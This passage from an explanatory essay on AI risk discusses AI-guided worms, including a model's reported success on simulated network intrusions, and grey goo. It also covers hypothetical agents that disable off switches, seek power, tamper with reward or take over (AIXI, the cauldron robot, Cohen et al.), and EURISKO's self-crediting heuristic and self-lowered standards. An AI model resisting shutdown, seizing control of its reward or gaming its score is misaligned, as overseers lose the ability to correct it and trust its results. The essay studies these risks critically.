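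Such a worm could kill many people, but it would leave machines, power stations and farmland physically intact in most places. Computers running other systems would also survive, as would the knowledge of how to reinstall the rest. The worm would therefore almost certainly not meet the fifth condition for an existential catastrophe, that survivors can never recover. A worm that deliberately damaged industrial equipment would do more lasting harm, but it would need to work on many kinds of equipment, and a fixed program can only attack the kinds its author prepared for.

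### Self-replicating nanomachines

A simple fixed program would be far more dangerous if it could copy physical machines as well as itself. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including more assemblers. If one took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw material first. Drexler warned that tough replicators able to feed on many substances could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

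The program would only have to direct the machine to collect material, build a copy and pass on the instructions. Bacteria do all of this without planning. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, whose genome would fit in about 130 kilobytes. It can grow only in a rich laboratory medium, so it is no threat, but it shows how small the instructions for a self-copying machine can be. The protections against worms would not help much. All living things are made largely of the same few elements, so their variety would protect them less than variety protects computers, and nobody can patch organisms or restore a forest from a backup. If the machines existed and escaped, they could plausibly meet all the remaining conditions.

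Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 how fast self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere, a process he called "ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment. The machines would need energy and suitable chemical elements, could travel only at a limited speed, and would give off heat as they broke down living matter. Freitas assumed about 100 megajoules per kilogram processed. At that rate, machines that consumed the biosphere slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months. Faster machines would give off more heat per hour and be easier to detect.

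This rules out Drexler's timescale of days for machines that nobody notices, but it does not rule out the catastrophe. Early detection helps only if people can stop the machines, so Freitas recommended research into defences as well as infrared monitoring from satellites. His estimate of 20 months also depends on how much energy he assumed the machines would need, which he could not measure because no such machines existed.

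Drexler later thought such an accident unlikely. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A nanofactory could stay in one place, like a printer, and use specially prepared chemicals that do not occur in nature. Its parts would have no way to move, feed on natural materials or evolve. Someone could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, so Phoenix and Drexler proposed a ban. But they thought building one would be very difficult and that there would be little reason to do it, and they worried more about other weapons made with the same technology.

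By their argument, an accident is unlikely, just as nobody would accidentally build a car that refuels itself in the forest. The argument is less reassuring about a person or state that wants to destroy everything, though such an attacker would face a much harder engineering problem than the builders of a nanofactory. Nobody has built even the basic assembler, and it may not be possible to build one that is both general and fast. The software is therefore the easy part of this threat, and nearly all the doubt is about the first condition, that somebody can build the system. An advanced AI might one day do the design work, but the catastrophe would then depend on the AI's abilities as well as on the simple program inside the machines.

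### What a learned model adds

A computer worm that used a learned model could find a new way in after defenders had closed the old one, which fixed code cannot do. In the earlier example, patching 90% of the machines reduced β/γ from 8 to 0.8. If a model then found another flaw that affected half of the patched machines, 55% of all machines would be vulnerable and β/γ would rise to 4.4. The defenders would have to patch faster than the model found flaws.

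Tests in 2026 suggest that models can already do much of the work of breaking into a network. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May. According to AISI, the later version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before.

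The improvement on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The result on "Cooling Tower" makes it more likely that the model really improved. But both networks were small and undefended, whereas staff at a real company might notice the intrusion halfway through and disconnect the affected machines. AISI's testers also explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access, according to a statement in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Evidence now exists outside simulations too, since AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

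Being able to break into one network also doesn't mean being able to spread across millions. The Morris worm was small enough to run on any machine it could infect, whereas the most capable AI models need far more memory and computing power than an office PC has. A worm guided by such a model would have to get instructions from a few large servers, which defenders could try to find and shut down. Smaller models could travel with the worm but would probably find fewer software flaws. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, although AI-written code can introduce new ones. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how quickly organisations install fixes. A month after the Morris worm spread in 1988, several vendors had still not supplied any.

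Even a worm that could adapt to every patch could not erase a disconnected backup or stop people from working on paper. To cause a permanent collapse, the model behind it would have to find flaws in software and also anticipate and block people's attempts to recover, which requires planning towards a goal.

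## AIXI and the cauldron robot, two agents written entirely by hand

In principle, a person could write every line of a program that plans towards a goal, rather than training a model to do it. Researchers have used two imaginary agents of this kind to work out what might go wrong. One is a robot told to fill a cauldron. Its program is a few lines long, apart from the parts that predict the world and propose plans. The other, AIXI, has a complete mathematical definition, but no computer can run it.

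### A robot that fills a cauldron

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, borrows a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then cannot stop it. Soares imagines that Mickey wrote a program instead of casting a spell. With a robot in place of the broom, it might look like this:

```
score(outcome):
    if the cauldron is full, return 1
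    otherwise, return 0

choose(plans):
    for each plan:
        predict the possible outcomes and their probabilities
        expected score = sum of (probability × score)
    return the plan with the highest expected score
```

Because the score is always 1 or 0, a plan's expected score is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. Soares points out that accurate prediction and clever search make up almost the whole problem of AI, so most of the work is in implementing the line that begins "predict". This section assumes for now that people have written that part without machine learning, though whether they could is a separate question.

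The robot's score leaves out nearly everything Mickey cares about. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares writes that Mickey's own score includes −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death, and many more terms that nobody has listed. The robot also never has a reason to stop. A 99.99% chance of a full cauldron scores higher than a 99.9% chance, so the robot will use any spare resources to raise the probability, for example by adding more water in case there is a leak.

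Suppose the robot has an off switch and predicts only a 98% chance of a full cauldron if it leaves the switch alone, because someone might turn it off too early, but a 99.9% chance if it disables the switch first. It therefore disables the switch. The robot is following its instructions exactly, and nothing in its program is about survival.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for disabling the switch would not reliably protect it, because the size of the penalty needed depends on the robot's predictions. The two plans differ by 0.999 − 0.98 = 0.019, so the penalty must exceed 0.019. If the workshop floods and Mickey runs for the switch, the chance of a full cauldron with the switch working might fall to 40%, and the penalty would then have to exceed 0.599. A penalty that Mickey had tuned on quiet days would be too small during the flood, when he most needed the switch.

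However large Mickey makes the penalty, it applies only to the actions he lists. The robot could leave the switch alone and instead lock the door or build a second robot. He therefore needs to penalize side effects in general, which will also discourage the work he wants done. Suppose filling the cauldron normally causes one unit of side effects, filling it and disabling the switch causes three, and doing nothing causes none. The penalty per unit must then be high enough to keep the robot from disabling the switch, but low enough that it still fills the cauldron.

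| Chance of a full cauldron if the robot leaves the switch alone | Penalties per unit that produce the behaviour Mickey wants |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0095 to 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| 20% | None |

In the last row, the robot disables the switch if the penalty is below about 0.33 and does nothing if it is higher.

Side effects are also hard to define. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of an earlier talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky that inspired Soares's, discusses several definitions. One penalizes a plan for each thing it disturbs in the robot's model of the world. But once the robot learned about gravity, it would conclude that every movement disturbs every particle slightly, so all plans would get the same penalty. Another penalizes a plan by how far the world ends up from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing. A robot told to cure cancer would then score best if the patient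 died anyway, because the death statistics would stay the same. It would also gain by tricking people into thinking it had done nothing.

Yudkowsky also considers rewarding the robot for obeying the switch. The robot would score 1 for a full cauldron while the switch is off, and 1 for suspending itself once the switch is pressed. Suspending itself is probably easier than keeping a cauldron full, so the robot would try to get someone to press the switch, or press it itself. Programmers could add a correction to the suspended score, equal to the best expected score from normal work minus the best expected score from suspension. The robot would then have no reason to press or block the switch, but also no reason to keep it working. If cutting the wire lowered the best suspended score from 1 to 0, the correction would rise by 1 and cancel the loss. The robot would act as if nobody will ever press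 the switch, and might delete the switch's code as useless.

Researchers have since found partial answers. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot that is unsure what a person wants can gain by letting that person decide whether to switch it off, because the decision is evidence of what the person wants. Ryan Carey replied in 2018 that this can fail if the robot has a wrong model of the person. Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 that an agent should pick at random from, say, the best 1% of the plans that people might ordinarily make, instead of searching for the best possible plan. A disastrous plan would then be at most 100 times as likely as it is among ordinary plans, so the risk is low if disastrous plans are rare enough among ordinary ones.

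The simplest way to keep a planner from resisting shutdown is to leave shutdown out of its model of the world. A chess program never resists anyone who closes it, because its model contains only the board. Soares mentions restricting a system to approved subjects that do not include its own shutdown. The cauldron argument therefore applies only to a planner whose model is broad enough to include its off switch and the people near it, but a robot in a real workshop might well need such a model.

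### AIXI's equation

Mickey's program does not specify how the robot predicts anything. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, filled this gap in theory in 2000 with AIXI. In each step *k*, the agent takes an action *a*ₖ and receives an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ, which is a number. This continues until step *m*, the end of its life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the simplest version in one line, written here with the range of each maximum and sum in brackets after it:

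aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum gives the agent's predictions. Each *q* is a computer program that represents a possible world, taking the agent's actions as input and producing observations and rewards. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. The sum covers every program that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then continues with the future that the agent is considering. ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight in the sum. This preference for short programs, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is called the universal prior.

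The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. The alternating maximums and sums describe how the agent plans. For each action, it averages over what it might observe next, assuming it will then choose the best action given that observation, and so on until step *m*. "Arg max" means it takes the action with the highest result.

Suppose the agent has one step left, and only two programs fit its past. A 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. A 13-bit program predicts the opposite. The shorter program gets eight times the weight, so the weighted average reward is 8/9 for going left and 1/9 for going right, and the agent goes left. If the longer program predicted a reward of 10 for going right, the average for going right would be 10/9, and the agent would go right even though that program has only 1/9 of the weight.

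AIXI learns by discarding programs that make a wrong prediction. Its formula contains nothing about cauldrons or people, so it starts out knowing almost nothing. Hutter writes that a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, because otherwise it would run out of battery. He proved that no other agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, even though Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

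### What AIXI would cost to run

No computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly. The last sum covers infinitely many programs, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell which of them will ever produce another observation. A computer could still keep improving its estimates by running more programs for longer. Mathematicians call a quantity "limit computable" if such estimates eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have.

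Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit computable in 2012, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved this false for a version with an endless future. One problem is that when two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates can keep changing which one is ahead. Leike and Hutter showed that an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable if it calculates future rewards slightly differently. Its designers would still never know whether they had run it long enough for its choice to settle.

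*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that respond within *t* steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXI*tl* uses only programs that it can prove never overestimate their reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Its computing time for each action is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, after a one-off search for proofs that takes far longer. If *l* is only 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, there are about 10^30 programs. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about 40,000 years to spend one operation on each. Hutter accepts that a direct implementation could at best handle toy problems.

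*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) introduced MC-AIXI, a version that people could run. It predicts the next bits of its input from the most recent ones, averaging over many ways of dividing that recent history into cases, instead of considering all programs. It also samples possible futures at random instead of examining every one, and takes more samples for actions that look promising. According to Hutter, the same program learned tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker, and Pac-Man by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules.

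That was impressive for a general method, but far from predicting what people will do about an off switch. AIXI fails the first of the five conditions for a catastrophe because nobody can build it, and MC-AIXI falls far short of the second, which is harm on the scale of a civilisation. The case for danger therefore concerns a future program that comes much closer to AIXI's abilities with a practical amount of computation.

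### Whether such an agent would seek power

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous if it were not designed carefully. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because each of these would help it win more games. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. Yudkowsky compares this to travelers who start by getting a ride to the airport, whether they are going to Toronto or Tokyo. An agent that collects computers need not value them for their own sake, just as the travelers need not value the ride.

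The argument shows that these actions are useful for many goals, but not that a particular agent would choose them. Breaking into another machine takes effort and may provoke a response, so a robot with modest abilities might do better by just playing chess. Omohundro's conclusion is more convincing for an agent that can expect such actions to succeed.

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measure an agent's power in a situation as roughly the best long-run reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose that shutting down leads to one permanent state, that staying on lets the agent choose among three others, and that each of the four states has a random reward drawn from the same distribution. An agent that cares almost entirely about the long run will shut down only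 if the shutdown state has the highest reward, which has a probability of one in four. With 99 other states to choose from, the probability is one in a hundred.

Their theorems are more general than this example, but they require that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which state it is in and always acts optimally. The options that one action leaves open must also include a copy of the options left by the other, one that differs only in the names of the states. Under these conditions, however someone assigns rewards to states, at least half of the ways of rearranging those rewards make the action with more options at least as likely to be optimal.

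Programmers do not choose goals at random, though. If they gave the highest reward to the state in which the agent is off, an optimal agent would turn itself off, and the theorems would still be true. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the wider argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that agents with random desires would lean towards keeping those desires and having more choices later, but would have no general tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves. He thought the tendencies he did find gave at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Turner has also warned against treating the 2021 paper as evidence about trained networks, which do not follow optimal policies. The theorems do show that an off switch is not safe by default. A designer has to make shutdown attractive, or at least neutral, and the cauldron example shows how difficult that is.

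AIXI's equation treats the agent as something outside the world that exchanges only actions and observations with it. None of the programs AIXI uses to model the world describes the computer that runs it as the source of its actions, so it might not understand what would happen if someone smashed that computer. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter treated death as a reward of zero from then on. An agent whose rewards are all positive then tries to stay alive, while one whose rewards are all negative tries to die. Subtracting the same number from every reward could turn the first kind of agent into the second, even though it looks like a harmless change of scale.

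### Agents that take control of their own reward

AIXI maximises the numbers that arrive at its reward input, whatever their source. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares imagines a box that displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. Given enough computing power, a simplified AIXI would become very good at answering, as long as nothing could damage the box. If it could open the box, its highest-scoring plan would probably be to alter the box to always give full marks.

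Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed a similar temptation in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave several versions of AIXI a "delusion box", a device that can change the agent's observations before they reach it. A reward-seeking agent would set the box to show maximum reward. It would then have nothing to gain from its original task but could still lose that reward if it were destroyed, so it would behave like an agent whose only aim is survival. A knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box, because it learns nothing from observations it made up.

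Hutter disagrees about the reward-seeker. He thinks AIXI would probably avoid tampering with its reward, just as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering would threaten its long-term survival. That argument depends on whether people can turn the agent off in response. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.9 per step for 1,000 steps, a total of 900. Tampering yields 1 per step, but the operators notice after 100 steps and turn the agent off, so the total is 100. The agent works honestly. If it could also stop the operators from intervening, tampering would yield 1,000, and Hutter's reason would no longer apply. In the same passage, he says that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them.

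Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne developed this into an account of catastrophe in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In their example, a box displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera passes that number to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can easily test them by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If it then receives a reward of 1, its best plan is to make sure the camera sees a 1 for as long as possible. Some small chance of interference always remains, so more energy and stronger defences always help a little, and the agent ends up competing with people for resources they need to live. This would explain why correction and recovery both fail, since people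 who regained control might take the camera back.

The paper's argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must be good at forming hypotheses, plan sensibly under uncertainty, and not start with a strong preference for the hypothesis its designers intended. It must also be able to test the two hypotheses without giving up much, and to take control and beat the people who try to stop it. An agent that plans only a few minutes ahead would gain little from a takeover, so its designers could avoid the problem by giving up long-term planning. Turner raised a different objection to arguments of this kind in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Rewards strengthen some behaviours when a neural network is trained, but the resulting network does not necessarily seek reward. That objection does not apply to AIXI, whose equation explicitly maximises reward. In this respect a learned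 model might be safer than the hand-written agent.

Designers could also define the goal in terms of the world instead of a reward signal. Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should first infer a model of its environment, then calculate its score from the model. Such an agent would gain nothing from a delusion box, because it would know that the box had changed only its observations. But somebody would have to write code that finds the things the goal refers to in the model. *MIRI's Approach* gives the example of programming an agent to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs with no labels for carbon atoms, and nobody knew how to find the atoms inside them.

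### Hypotheses that nobody wrote

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that some of those programs might also be hostile. A short program can describe a universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in it. They might realise that agents elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions, and that such an agent would read certain events in their universe as predictions. They could then predict the agent's observations accurately for years to gain its trust, and mislead it when its decision mattered to them. People call this the argument that the universal prior is malign.

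The argument depends on which program is shorter. An honest program has to describe the laws of our universe and where in it to find the agent's camera. A hostile program has to describe the beings' universe and where to read their message, but it does not have to specify the camera, because the beings work out which one to imitate. If this made the hostile program ten bits shorter, it would have 1,024 times the weight of the honest one. Both programs would fit the evidence equally well, so more observations would not change the ratio until the beings made a false prediction.

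One reply is that the hostile program may not be shorter. The beings would have to guess which universal computer the agent uses, choose among a vast number of agents to deceive, and perhaps compete with beings in other universes who want something else. A more practical reply is that simulating our world inside another one would take immense computing power. AIXI*tl* limits how long each program may run, and MC-AIXI cannot represent such programs. Each hostile program could also deceive the agent only once, because a false prediction eliminates it. Leike and Hutter note that Solomonoff's method makes only slightly more errors than a predictor that knows the true probabilities. But one error could be enough to cause a catastrophe if it led to an irreversible action.

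The malign prior is probably the least likely of these routes to disaster, since it requires both an agent close to AIXI and a lot of luck about program lengths. But much simpler searches can also return solutions that their authors never thought of and may not understand. Soares describes an experiment from 2002 in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up a signal from a nearby computer, without using the board's capacitors, which human designers would have considered essential. Someone who had read every line of the evolutionary program would not have predicted this design.

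AIXI's one-line equation looks the same whichever universal computer *U* is chosen, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend drastically on that choice. An unlucky choice could give most of the weight to worlds in which any departure from some fixed routine means no reward ever again. AIXI would then expect this, follow the routine and never find out that it was mistaken.

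Readable source code therefore shows how an agent searches, but not necessarily what it will find. AIXI is also partly written and partly learned. People wrote its rules for learning and planning, but its experience determines which programs it uses to predict the world, and those programs could be as hard to understand as the weights of a neural network. The cauldron robot would be a clearer example of dangerous hand-written software if people had written its model of the world too.

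### Why MIRI studied agents with unlimited computing power

MIRI chose its research problems by asking what people would still be unable to do if the task were much easier, such as with a computer the size of Jupiter. It never aimed to run the resulting programs. Yudkowsky argues that someone who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand what the problem is. *MIRI's Approach* compares this method to the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play it perfectly, by examining every possible sequence of moves. After that, researchers had a clear idea of what they were trying to approximate, though it took more than four decades before Deep Blue beat the world champion.

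By this test, Soares thought in 2017 that people knew more about making an agent powerful than about making one safe. With a large enough computer, he could write a program based on AIXI that would strongly change the future in no particular direction, but not one that would put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. He also did not expect that understanding human language would make an agent safe, because the agent could know what people mean and still pursue the objective in its code.

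That is right about an agent with a fixed, explicit score, such as the cauldron robot. It is less clear that research on such agents helps with systems that nobody designs this way, and neural networks have advanced a long way without a theory like Shannon's. In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time.

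## EURISKO, Cyc and Stockfish, or how far hand-written AI has got

The cauldron robot would be dangerous only if somebody could write the line of its program that predicts what will happen in the workshop. Programmers have tried to put that kind of knowledge into code since the 1950s. Three of the efforts that got furthest were EURISKO, a program that devised its own rules of thumb; Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense; and Stockfish, a chess program that could beat any human even before its developers added a neural network.

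### A program that made its own rules

Before EURISKO, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called AM, which explored mathematics. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that he gave it 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic recommended studying the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another recommended looking for extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. But after about 200 discoveries, the share of new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat said this was because he had written the heuristics for sets, and they worked badly on numbers. In 1976 he started work on EURISKO, which could produce new heuristics as well as new concepts.

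EURISKO stored each concept as a record with labelled slots, including a rating of its worth from 0 to 1,000 (Lenat, 1983). A heuristic was also a record, with slots for its conditions and actions, so one heuristic could modify another. EURISKO kept lists of tasks and the reasons for doing them. It took the task with the highest rating, ran the heuristics that applied to it, recorded how long they took and what they produced, and adjusted the ratings.

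One heuristic, for example, was to generalise any operation with a long record of success. A heuristic called H12 had such a record, so EURISKO made a copy of it and changed the "and" between two of its conditions to "or". The copy's conditions were met much more often than H12's, but it was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, did well enough in later use to become permanent.

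No person wrote that rule, but anyone can read it. EURISKO therefore falls somewhere between conventional software and a learned model. Experience changed its ratings and rules, but the rules were still short pieces of code.

### Two Traveller championships

In the war game Traveller, players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships, making about 50 choices for each ship. Lenat, who had never played it, typed in 146 concepts from the rulebooks and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, and EURISKO simulated battles between variations of the fleet. After each battle, it compared the winner with the loser and proposed rules that would have favoured the winning design. Johnson reports that EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles, which took 1,300 hours of computing.

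EURISKO lowered its rating of energy guns from 500 to 100 because enough armour made a ship immune to them. Under a more general rule, the best choice was usually just short of the most extreme one allowed. EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Most of its opponents had about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, four exchanges of fire left EURISKO with 46 ships and its opponent with one.

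EURISKO's fleet won the American championship in July 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. He won again because many of the general heuristics still applied. The organisers said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he withdrew.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%. Every morning, he deleted the rules he thought were wrong and raised the ratings of those he liked. He wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone, and that the program came up with all the innovative designs. But the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so at least one other entrant had noticed the same weakness in the game.

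The designs also exploited the rulebook. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit still left enough crew. Lenat accepted that little of this would apply to a real navy. He also concluded that automated discovery works only where a program can simulate its experiments or carry them out directly. Traveller's rules defined everything that could happen in a battle, which made simulation easy. The cauldron robot would have no such rules for what the people around it might do.

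### The rule that claimed credit for other rules' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a rating of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but at first they could not work out what it did so well. They monitored it and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not want. The heuristics could edit any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he eventually blocked them from editing a small part of it.

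Lenat later described another failure. Some mornings he found that EURISKO had changed its own standards so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries. It could then meet its goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. To prevent this, he had to add a rule that the program could not modify.

Specification gaming therefore requires only a score and a process that keeps whatever scores well, not a neural network. Lenat could find the cause because H59 was readable, but he found it only after the rating had risen. The repair was easy partly because the program had no model of Lenat or of what he might do to its code. EURISKO acted wrongly, as the third condition for a catastrophe requires, but it could not cause serious harm or stop anyone from correcting it.

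### Why the new rules ran out

EURISKO did less well in mathematics than in Traveller. Lenat gave it about 200 mathematical concepts and 50 heuristics. After about 500 hours, it had considered another thousand concepts. Of these, 200 were interesting, but only 11 of those were valuable new heuristics, and none was a powerful rule about sets or numbers.

Suppose 50 heuristics lead to 11 useful new ones, and each later generation produces new ones at the same rate, 0.22 per heuristic. The next two generations add about 2.4 and 0.5, and the total levels off at 50/(1 − 0.22), or about 64. If each heuristic led to more than one equally productive new one, the number would keep growing, as a worm spreads when each infected machine infects more than one other. This is only a rough illustration, because EURISKO also had more general heuristics, and a single very good heuristic could be as useful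 as dozens of others.

Lenat thought the way he had represented knowledge was much of the problem. AM worked by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp, the language it was written in, and many mathematical ideas are short in Lisp. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets produces a new concept that makes sense. But some heuristics filled more than a page, and a small change usually ruined them. Lenat divided their code among many specialised slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and far more of the changes then worked. People had to do most of this redesign, though EURISKO suggested some new slots.

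Outsiders were less impressed. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Nobody could check the details of EURISKO, because Lenat never published its code. After Lenat died in 2023, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code was in a Stanford archive, and seveno4's *EURISKO* now provides a copy that people can run. A modern computer should get through EURISKO's tasks much faster, but if EURISKO lacked good heuristics, the extra speed would only make it stop producing new ideas sooner.

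### Cyc and the cost of common sense

Lenat came to believe that people avoid running out of ideas in this way by drawing analogies from an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge. In 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write that knowledge down. Examples in Lenat (1995) include "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks leave such facts out because their readers already know them, so Cyc's staff had to think of the facts themselves and enter them in a logical language.

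Cyc can deduce that Fred is awake from the first example and the fact that Fred is eating. Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that even long chains of such deductions can be trustworthy, because people can check every step and where each fact came from. But finding the right chain is difficult. If ten rules could apply at each step, there are ten billion possible chains of ten steps, and each new rule can add more. Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat at first thought this search was the main problem.

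Liu's *Cyc* puts the project's total after 40 years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is about $7 and eight minutes of work per rule, although Lenat estimated 80 minutes for each early rule, including discussion and testing. He had expected that by about 1995 Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. He later moved the date back, but Cyc never reached that point.

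Cyc found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a certain heart operation, and the system was supposed to explain why it chose each patient. This is useful, but an expert system could do it, so it isn't evidence of general intelligence. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and may never reach maturity, and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. Outsiders may have missed some successes because of that secrecy, but a company with a generally intelligent program would have had strong reasons to show it.

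Lenat and Marcus are much more favourable to Cyc. They say it can reason in real time in a very expressive logic, which most such systems avoid because it is slow. But they too conclude that a trustworthy general AI will have to combine this approach with large language models. Lenat had by then spent almost 40 years writing down common sense, and he no longer argued that it would be enough by itself.

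### Stockfish before and after 2020

Stockfish, a free chess program first released in 2008, shows what hand-written code can do when the problem is narrow. The program searches through possible moves and replies, and drops a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than another it has already examined. Until 2020, it scored positions with a hand-written formula that added and subtracted points for things like pieces, pawn structure and king safety.

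Since 2013 Stockfish's developers have tested proposed changes on a system called Fishtest. Volunteers lend their computers, which play the new version against the old one until a statistical test accepts or rejects the change. Elo ratings measure chess strength, and a player rated *d* points higher should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points. A change worth two Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to only 50.3%. If 60% of games are draws, that difference reaches twice the standard error after about 48,000 games. This testing let many people make tiny improvements without agreeing on why they worked, and Stockfish gained about 120 Elo points in Fishtest's first year.

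By early 2020, Stockfish 11 was rated about 3,500 on lists for chess programs, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a 600-point gap would mean an expected score of about 3% for the human. The developers had tuned some of the numbers in the formula automatically, so Stockfish was not purely hand-written even then, but people had written every term and could say what each was for.

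Learned systems had already passed the hand-written Stockfish. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics said the conditions were unfair to Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer match, published in 2018, with 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions, which they had trained largely on positions scored by the hand-written version. In their tests the network raised Stockfish's rating by about 90 Elo points, enough to score 63% against the previous version. In 2023 they deleted the hand-written scoring formula, though Stockfish still uses a hand-written search.

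The hand-written version had been gaining roughly 50 points a year, so the network gave it about two years of progress at once. In chess, writing the rules by hand was slower than learning them, but it still produced a superhuman player.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

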